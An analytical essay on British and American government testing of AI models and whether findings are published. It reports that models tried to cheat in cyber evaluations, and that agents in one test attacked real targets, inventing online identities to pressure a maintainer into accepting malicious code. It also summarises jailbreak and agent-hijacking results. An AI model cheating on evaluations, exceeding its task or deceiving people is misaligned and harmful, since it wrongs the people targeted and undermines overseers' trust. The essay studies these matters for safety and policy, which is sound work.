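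The hacking results were unremarkable. The American testers gave the model 40 public challenges, and it solved 13, one fewer than their best comparison model. The British testers used a different set, and it solved 36% of the "apprentice"-level challenges, against 29% for their best comparison model.

The American testers used jailbreaks that were already public and got past the safeguards in most cases. The British testers added some of their own and also got through routinely. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness, and they called their findings preliminary.

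AISI withheld its biology results, but the American testers published theirs, including the finding that the model sometimes beat human experts at research questions when it had specialist software. Readers could therefore tell which model AISI had tested and which subject's results it had withheld.

The two institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 and published a second joint report on 18 December 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic withdrew, and both gave the testers deep access to their safeguards in 2025. In November 2025, AISI published tests of three more Anthropic models for misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against their developers' or users' intentions. One was a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. But AISI's blog lists no joint report with the American institute on an American model after the o1 report.

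### Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Star.

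*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI ran. In expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The harder test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimated that this would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

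AISI was equally specific about the test's limits. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended company. The model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

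This was a capability finding, and reporting it privately would have achieved little because Anthropic already thought the model was dangerous. AISI also advised people running vulnerable networks to install security updates regularly, control who can access their systems and keep comprehensive logs. Nothing in its post would have helped anyone carry out an attack.

Security experts cited the findings widely, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood explained them to its readers in *That Mythos moment*. The firm pointed out that AISI had run the same tests on AI models since 2023 and could compare their results directly. This was useful because some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI later examined that suspicion in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, gathering all the public evidence it could find. Without independent results, a larger share of that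 evidence would have come from Anthropic.

Anthropic kept cooperating. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Microsoft was not deterred either, and on 5 May it announced a new partnership with AISI that included tests of its safeguards.

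However, the Mythos report is weak evidence that developers will tolerate criticism. It mostly supported Anthropic's public claims that the model was alarmingly capable, so the company had little reason to resent the government body for publishing it.

### Less welcome findings

Some of AISI's other publications were harder on the developers. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. On 21 July it reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, meaning that the model did something prohibited or outside the task to succeed. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) singled out OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

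Two weeks later AISI had to report an incident in its own testing. In late July it was running a cyber exercise with seven models, with the developers' filters switched off and internet access deliberately left on. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. The agents had been acting against real people and organisations.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

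AISI gave the number of runs for each model, so readers can work out a rate. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, about a fifth, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. A large caveat is that the runs were not independent. One agent's sustained effort accounted for most of the actions, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

The institute openly acknowledged that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. It also acknowledged that, in some runs, a faulty prompt misled the agent into treating rule-breaking as the only way to solve the task. OpenAI had made a similar mistake in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

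Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind. AISI released the report on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem. Axios covered it the same day in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, AISI published an account of the security changes it had made and a separate study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

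OpenAI still let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. AISI wanted to know whether the new model would carry out a supply-chain attack, as Mythos 5 had, by planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. This time a second AI model simulated the whole environment, so nothing GPT-6 Astra did could reach a real system.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. It did so in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour, so the figure is not a forecast of what ordinary users would see, but it was still awkward for a company that had just launched the model.

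On 1 December, AISI published results for three OpenAI models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers, unlike those of The Last Ones, had not planted a way in. Both Astra models solved it. AISI again ran the tests with the cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do, so OpenAI was still giving AISI privileged access two months after the September report.

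### The American halt

The US government became more secretive over the same period. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department posted a page on the new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, then took it down the same month. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's general website, which lacked the details. Neither the department nor the White House immediately answered when Reuters asked why, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. The Next Web cautioned that the deletion did not mean the testing had ended.

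President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the classified cyber assessments, on 2 June. Under the text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to do three things:

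- ask the government whether a model they are building is likely to qualify
- give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners, who would use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not the public launch, so officials could see a model well over a month before ordinary users do. The period was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

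The order's stated aims are to protect government and private computer systems and to stop adversaries from stealing American technology. These are good reasons for some secrecy. A company that hands over an unreleased model can fairly expect officials to keep it safe, and the order's confidentiality and nondisclosure terms apply to that access. But the Congressional Research Service noted that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems could create an attractive target for attackers.

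However, the order does not require CAISI to stop publishing. It doesn't name CAISI, and its classified process covers only cyber capabilities, not biology or the strength of a chatbot's safeguards.

The instruction to stop came separately, if the unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal's 9 June story are right. They described it as a pause while the government put the order into effect, during which CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. According to Gizmodo's summary, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, so rivalry between agencies may have contributed, along with the concern about misuse. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

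The developers do not seem to have asked for the halt. Just a week earlier, OpenAI had called for the government to strengthen CAISI.

In a letter of 26 June, Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open findings help later researchers and that the NSA and CAISI could work side by side (Budd, 2026). This seems right, since the NSA could keep its classified benchmarks while CAISI published the results of ordinary tests. In August, members of Congress also began asking why the reports had stopped.

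A pause tied to the order should have been short, because the order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that, according to a White House official, they had met the deadline. Yet the Associated Press found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The halt was not complete, because CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, on 23 July (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

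Leadership turnover at CAISI may also explain some of its silence. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. A small institute without a permanent leader might publish less even if nobody had told it to stop.

In the same Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, two former officials said anonymously that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead the center to soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, but said that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

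### Keeping the rules secret

The White House also had not published the framework for the new testing system by 10 September, although agencies had finished it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Protect Democracy's lawsuit had produced 132 pages of records by 15 September. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, reviewed them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) and found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages revealed little except that the president's science adviser and the US chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

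Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that making such rules in secret invites corruption and avoidable mistakes. She expected to agree soon on a timetable for further releases. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote that it would not produce key documents, as The Information reported.

Keeping the framework's rules secret is much harder to defend than keeping test findings secret, though people often treat it as part of the same argument as the halt to CAISI's reports. A finding may describe a weakness that criminals could use, and a developer may need time to fix it. The rules cover matters such as which agency tests a model, how long it has and what happens if the model crosses the threshold, and keeping them secret doesn't help any developer repair anything. Someone could accept every argument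 for private repair and still want the framework published, with any classified thresholds removed.

Published rules would also make it easier to interpret silence about findings. If the public knew that the NSA tested every model above a certain size for 30 days, people could at least infer that a new model of that size had been tested. Now they can't tell whether the government has tested a model, declined to test it or never received it.

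### America first

Washington's new approach began to affect the British testers in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before AISI did. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This is a respectable reason, because if a new model can find flaws that older ones miss, a government will want to use it on its own networks first. That supports a short delay, but AISI works to tight deadlines, and a delay of a few weeks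 could easily mean that it gets a model only after the public does.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. It said the model was available only to a group of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Kelly counted it as the second model in a month that the company had not submitted to AISI.

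The White House had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October, but it is unclear whether AISI got all of its access back. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, did not say whether Anthropic had resumed sharing its models, and neither company nor the White House had responded to Reuters.

### Did publishing cost AISI its access?

AISI published an embarrassing report about Mythos 5 on 4 August, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 the next month, which looks suspicious at first. The table shows what happened after this report and four other critical or revealing ones.

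| Report | Main finding | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | Testers routinely got past its safeguards | Anthropic gave AISI other models, including an unreleased version of Opus 4.5 in 2025 |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | First model to finish a 32-step simulated attack | Anthropic let AISI test a newer version by mid-May |
| Cheating in cyber tests, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests | OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release |
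| Incident report, August 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real targets | OpenAI kept cooperating; Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, apparently at the White House's request |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Attacks in 29.2% of simulations | OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off |

Retaliation is a poor explanation for the one loss of access. The White House made the same request to OpenAI, and the official who defended it talked about American companies and American systems, not about anything AISI had written. The administration had also been controlling access to new models since well before September. In July it was deciding which companies got them, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

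The timing of the reversal is also evidence against retaliation. AISI published its unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, a few days after news of the request came out. The White House relented within two weeks, which would have been strange timing if it had been punishing AISI for its reports.

American officials might also reasonably have hesitated to send AISI an even stronger model after the August incident, in which it had let an agent run on the open internet with its filters off. No official has publicly given this as a reason. If it did influence them, the cause would have been the security failure, not the decision to disclose it. But an institute that feared losing access would then be tempted to hide its next accident.

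So AISI would probably have lost access in September even if it had never published anything. Keeping its findings private doesn't protect AISI from an American decision about who tests first. A legal right of access in Britain might not protect it either, if the US government told American companies to keep a model in the US.

This does not prove that testers can publish whatever they like. AISI chooses what to release, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. It may be holding back the findings that would annoy developers most, in which case the table shows only that developers tolerate the rest. The record is also short. The best evidence is that OpenAI has kept cooperating since July despite several new reasons to be annoyed, but that covers only one company over five months.

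Companies may also feel safer refusing Britain than refusing the United States. The US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026 and could restrict other models, so developers have strong reasons to cooperate with American testers whether or not those testers publish their findings. Fear of losing access is therefore a weaker excuse for not publishing at CAISI than at AISI, which has less power and publishes more.

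CAISI may have gained something from its silence since June, such as earlier access or franker conversations with engineers, as supporters of confidentiality would predict. But it has published nothing that would let outsiders compare its access before and after the halt, and AISI was receiving models from OpenAI with their safeguards switched off throughout the same months.

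## Why criticise Chinese models openly and American ones privately?

CAISI kept reporting on Chinese models after June 2026, when officials reportedly told it to stop publishing. It released an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, on 17 July. Its joint report with AISI on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 followed six days later. On 17 September it published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues noted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). CAISI does not seem to have published a report on an American model in those months.

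The difference began before the halt. The center's last report devoted to an American model appears to be the one on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, when the center was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Between then and June 2026, it published three evaluations of Chinese models.

A government can have good reasons to treat another country's models differently. But the arguments for confidentiality are mostly about attackers, access and unreliable tests, and some of those arguments apply wherever the developer is based.

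### The DeepSeek evaluation

The best-known of these reports is about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open-weight model R1 became popular worldwide in early 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

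To test security, CAISI ran DeepSeek and American models as agents in a simulated environment and tried to hijack them. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details. In one test, the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for the American models (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

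CAISI also tried a common jailbreak. With it, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Other parts of the evaluation had little to do with security. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

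Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, used the results to promote American products. In NIST's announcement, he said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a supporter who thought CAISI had confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

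The jailbreak result confirmed an earlier warning. About eight months earlier, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and it failed to block any of them (Fortune, 2025). Anyone who wanted to misuse R1 could have learned of its weakness long before CAISI published. CAISI added a test of several models under one procedure, with a government's name on the result.

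### Were the safeguards comparable?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets its trained refusals but has to supply any input and output filters.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI explained that it tested the American models through cloud services and kept the developers' filters on for the safeguard and security tests, as they would be for an ordinary customer. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, without using Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services. CAISI warned that testing those services might give different results, particularly for security and safeguards.

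The 2025 tests probably followed a similar arrangement. Ticong wrote that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights, but this can only be true of the open-weight ones, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't let people download GPT-5 or Opus 4.

If so, the 94% and 8% figures partly compare a bare model with a finished product. That is fair for a business choosing between downloading DeepSeek and subscribing to GPT-5, but it is poor evidence of which company trained its model better, or of how DeepSeek's own app would respond. The same doubt applies to the hijacking result, since filters can also catch hidden instructions.

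The obvious like-for-like comparison was with gpt-oss, which CAISI could also run on its own servers without OpenAI's filters. But NIST's announcement groups the American models together, so readers can't tell how gpt-oss did.

For tests of ability, CAISI did the reverse in 2026 and used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level filters disabled, so that the filters wouldn't hide what the models could do. It published the scores with the models named. On ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%.

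Ordinary customers couldn't have run those tests, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have given CAISI privileged access. CAISI published named results from that access in July 2026, a month after the reported halt, so confidentiality can't have been a strict condition of all such access.

### The later reports

CAISI's later evaluations were often more favourable to Chinese developers. In December 2025, CAISI said Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released. CAISI measured the model's abilities, censorship and popularity, but not its resistance to jailbreaks or hijacking.

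The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, also left out jailbreaks and hijacking. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a gap of about two months, but CAISI included tests whose questions weren't public, and V4 did worse on those.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from exam marking. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

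1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

The method then estimates the values that best fit all the results. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed more than 90% of the time.

The same report partly reversed one of the 2025 headlines. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. An agency that only wanted to advertise American AI could easily have left this out.

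CAISI (2026) also described GLM-5.2's security as "mixed". In the hijacking test, the model worked as an agent, and CAISI hid instructions in the invented emails, calendars and documents it used. For each scenario, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

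GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak. But it never refused to help build working exploits in 10 tasks with no stated malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The Kimi K3 report said less about the American models, which it didn't name. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" got through 28.5. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, could only call them "unnamed" when reporting that they averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, against Kimi K3's 32.2%. CAISI had named its American comparison models in the GLM-5.2 report six days earlier, and that doesn't seem to have endangered anyone.

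### The case for treating Chinese models differently

The simplest defence is that CAISI is following instructions. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to research and publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. NIST cited this instruction when it released the DeepSeek results. CAISI has a small budget and has to put assigned work first.

The instruction explains why CAISI publishes its findings about Chinese models, but not why it keeps those about American models private. According to NIST, the plan also assigns CAISI to assess American systems, and nothing in NIST's account rules out publishing the results.

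Strategic competition is a more substantial reason. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The two chairmen compared these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

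The chairmen think AI could be a worse problem than equipment. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Finding all the copies is much harder than finding a piece of equipment, so an early warning is more useful.

They also worry about misuse by criminals. Several large South Korean financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October 2026, and the committee cited public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

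A third defence is that CAISI has no practical way to get these flaws fixed. It has no agreement with DeepSeek, no regular meetings with its engineers, and no way to recall copies that Americans have already downloaded, so warning users may be the most useful thing it can do. Lawmakers can also use public findings, as the committee did when it cited NIST's judgement that Z.ai's model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet.

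These are good arguments for publishing findings about Chinese models, but much weaker ones for hiding findings about American models. A company that hears only about DeepSeek's flaws may switch to an American model and give it too much access. CAISI knows this would be a mistake, because it helped analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they succeeded at least once against every model.

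CAISI's post on the contest said that the models differed sharply and that such comparisons could help users understand the risks of each one. But it didn't name any of the 13 models, leaving readers to look for details in a separate research paper. It did name DeepSeek when it mentioned the earlier evaluation.

### Did CAISI tell DeepSeek first?

NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek results doesn't mention any advance notice to the company, and neither do its announcements about Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. In 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes gave Anthropic their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release. CAISI may have contacted the Chinese developers without saying so.

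A private warning to DeepSeek might have achieved something, because the company has acted on one before. In early 2025 researchers found a way to extract DeepSeek's system prompt, the hidden instructions that shape how its chatbot behaves. DeepSeek patched the problem after they reported it, according to SecurityWeek. However, DeepSeek only had to fix a service on its own servers, which is much easier than fixing copies of a model on other people's computers.

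Whether a repair would help Americans depends on the flaw. Better training against malicious requests does little to stop a determined criminal, who can download the model and remove the refusals. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing. But hijacking is an attack on the model's user, who has no reason to remove the protection. If DeepSeek made its next model harder to hijack, every American business that installed it would be safer. GLM-5.2's results suggest that Chinese developers can make progress on this.

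Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July, which would let anyone download the model. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published their finding that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks in their tests. At most four days remained before the planned release, so it would have been sensible to tell Moonshot AI as soon as the testers knew.

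Z.ai left a longer gap the following month, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. American officials might have been reluctant to take part even if Z.ai had invited them. The company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, and giving it technical advice could raise legal problems that a public report does not. Officials might also not want to help a Chinese competitor.

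The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. The assessment would cover jailbreaks and agent hijacking, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation of the proposal, *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Three days is long enough to warn users about a serious weakness, but not to report it privately, wait for a repair and test the repair.

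### Four cases

This table shows how the reasons for confidentiality described earlier apply to four kinds of model. If nationality were irrelevant, the two open-weight columns would be nearly identical.

| Reason for confidentiality | Unreleased American model | Released American open-weight model | Chinese open-weight model | Foreign model offered only as a service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers could use an open flaw | Only if released models share the weakness | Yes, and nobody can patch downloaded copies | Yes, and nobody can patch downloaded copies | Yes, until the company repairs it |
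| Developers allow deeper access | Yes | Not needed to test a downloaded copy | Not needed to test a downloaded copy | No, if testers use an ordinary account |
| Testers could lose access | Yes | Not to this model, but perhaps to the developer's next one | No | The company could close their account |
| Developers could train models on the tests | Yes, if questions leak | Yes, if questions leak | Yes, if questions leak | Yes, if questions leak |
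| Tests draw on classified knowledge | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test | Depends on the test |
| Early results could mislead | Yes, because the model may change before launch | Less, because the downloaded copy stays the same | Less, because the downloaded copy stays the same | Yes, because the company can change the model at any time |

The open-weight columns differ only in the row about losing access. OpenAI could respond to a harsh report on gpt-oss by withholding its next closed model, whereas DeepSeek gives CAISI no access to withdraw. The difference is real, but developers have mostly kept cooperating with AISI after unflattering reports.

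DeepSeek can't repair the copies of R1 that people have downloaded, so a published attack on R1 could work for years, whereas OpenAI can repair ChatGPT for everyone at once. If attackers were CAISI's main concern, it would do the opposite of what it does now, and be most cautious about publishing attacks on DeepSeek's models and most open about American services that have been repaired.

CAISI could reply that it published only how often attacks on DeepSeek worked, not new attacks, and that the jailbreak it used was already well known. That is a good reply, but it would also justify the same kind of report on an American model. The US AI Safety Institute published one in 2024, which reported that public jailbreaks usually got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards.

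In the hijacking contest, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way around. Publishing a working attack on the best-defended model could therefore endanger users of many other models, more so than publishing an attack on a weak one. This might often mean keeping attacks on American models secret, but because of their robustness rather than their origin. The same reasoning doesn't apply to publishing how often attacks succeed.

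An unreleased American model deserves the most confidentiality, but most of the reasons for it stop applying at launch or soon after.

A foreign service should get much the same treatment as an American one already on sale. Its provider can fix a flaw for all its customers, so a private report and a deadline make sense even without an access agreement. If the provider ignores the report, the testers can publish and lose at most their account.

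### What gpt-oss adds

CAISI's choice of which models to criticise openly has two plausible explanations. It may publish flaws in models that people can download, because nobody can recall the copies and users need a warning, or it may publish flaws in Chinese models because they are Chinese. Most of the evidence fits both, since nearly all the Chinese models CAISI has reported on are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

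OpenAI's gpt-oss is American and open-weight, so the two explanations lead to different predictions about it. If CAISI mainly wants to warn people about models that nobody can patch, gpt-oss is an obvious one to warn them about.

OpenAI's gpt-oss was also more popular than the Chinese models. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads in its first month as DeepSeek R1, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. These figures imply that gpt-oss had more than twice as many first-month downloads as R1. If it had serious flaws, many more people may have needed a warning about them.

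The gpt-oss model was also strong enough to matter. In the Kimi K2 report, it scored 49.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 40% for DeepSeek V3.1. It also beat V3.1 on CVE-Bench, another hacking test. A criminal who removed its safeguards would have had a better hacking tool than DeepSeek's best model of the time, at least by those two measures.

Yet CAISI does not seem to have published a report on gpt-oss's flaws. The model appears in the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 evaluations as an American comparison, with scores on cyber, software, science and mathematics tests and a measure of its popularity. NIST's announcements don't give its own jailbreak or hijacking rates.

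This is evidence that nationality matters, because the need to warn users can't explain the omission, but it isn't conclusive. CAISI has few staff and a specific instruction to study Chinese models, and gpt-oss was never the most capable American model. CAISI may also want to avoid annoying OpenAI, which supplies it with more important models. Meta isn't among the five developers with agreements, so an open-weight model from Meta would be a better test of this. If CAISI published a report on such a model's flaws, its dependence on developers would look like a better explanation than nationality.

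### The 8% that everyone could read

CAISI published security findings about American models in its DeepSeek evaluation, including an 8% jailbreak rate and a 4% rate for stealing login codes. Publishing them did not give criminals a new attack, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still among CAISI's partners when NIST announced the newer agreements in May 2026.

Publishing an American result on its own is probably no more dangerous than publishing it next to a worse Chinese one, because a criminal learns the same thing about the American models either way. The main difference is that the comparison makes the American companies look good.

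The combined figure is also less useful to a buyer than it seems. In an invented example, two American models comply with 2% of malicious requests under a jailbreak and a third complies with 20%, for an average of 8%. A hospital that saw only the average might choose the third model and assume its protection was typical of American models. Ticong reported that the American models' compliance varied from 5% to 12%, a smaller spread but still enough to matter to a buyer.

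CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 was more specific, giving separate safeguard results for named American models, including GPT-5.5 and several versions of Opus. Someone choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic could learn something from these results, but would have to find them in a report about a Chinese model.

The contrast was especially visible in May 2026. On 1 May, CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models that named the models and gave their scores. Four days later, NIST announced the new testing agreements with American companies. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* pointed out that the administration didn't disclose the details of the agreements or what controls it might impose after a bad result.

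### Why readers might stop believing the results

Selective publication can make a true result less convincing. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that American models are generally more secure than Chinese ones. Suppose also that the American model would win 90% of fair comparisons if they are, and 50% if there is no general difference.

If CAISI publishes every comparison and the American model wins the first three, a reader who started at 50% should become about 85% confident that American models are more secure. Three wins in a row have a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729 if American models are more secure and 0.5³ = 0.125 if they aren't, and 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) is about 0.85.

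Now suppose CAISI runs many comparisons and publishes only three that the American model won. It could nearly always find three such wins, whichever theory was true. The reader's estimate should then stay at about 50%, even though each published result is accurate.

CAISI has given good reasons to trust what it reports about a particular Chinese model. It published DeepSeek V4's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Before testing V4, it committed itself to a set of benchmarks, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced some of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own results to check that it had set up the models correctly.

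But they don't help with the results CAISI leaves out. CAISI has committed to benchmarks but not to publishing on every model it tests, and readers know it has completed dozens of evaluations they can't see. They also know what its political superiors want. After Lutnick's remarks, a foreign official could reasonably wonder whether the Commerce Department would have released the DeepSeek report if DeepSeek had won.

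A Chinese editor who introduced the think tank's proposal on Huxiu argued that the various "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American government to suppress China. The editor was writing about that report, not CAISI's tests, and didn't show that the report's technical claims are wrong. But this charge would be harder to make against a tester that published the same measurements for both countries' models.

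The House Homeland Security Committee found that American businesses are increasingly adopting Chinese models, mainly because the models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. CAISI's warnings may have slowed adoption but haven't stopped it, perhaps simply because of these advantages. A company tempted by the lower price needs to know how much less secure the Chinese model is than the American model it would otherwise buy.

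Budd, who wants CAISI to publish more, praised it for showing "in a public fashion" how Chinese models compare with American ones, and presented this as a way to maintain American leadership. More reports on American models could also help maintain that leadership, if those models are as secure as their developers claim.

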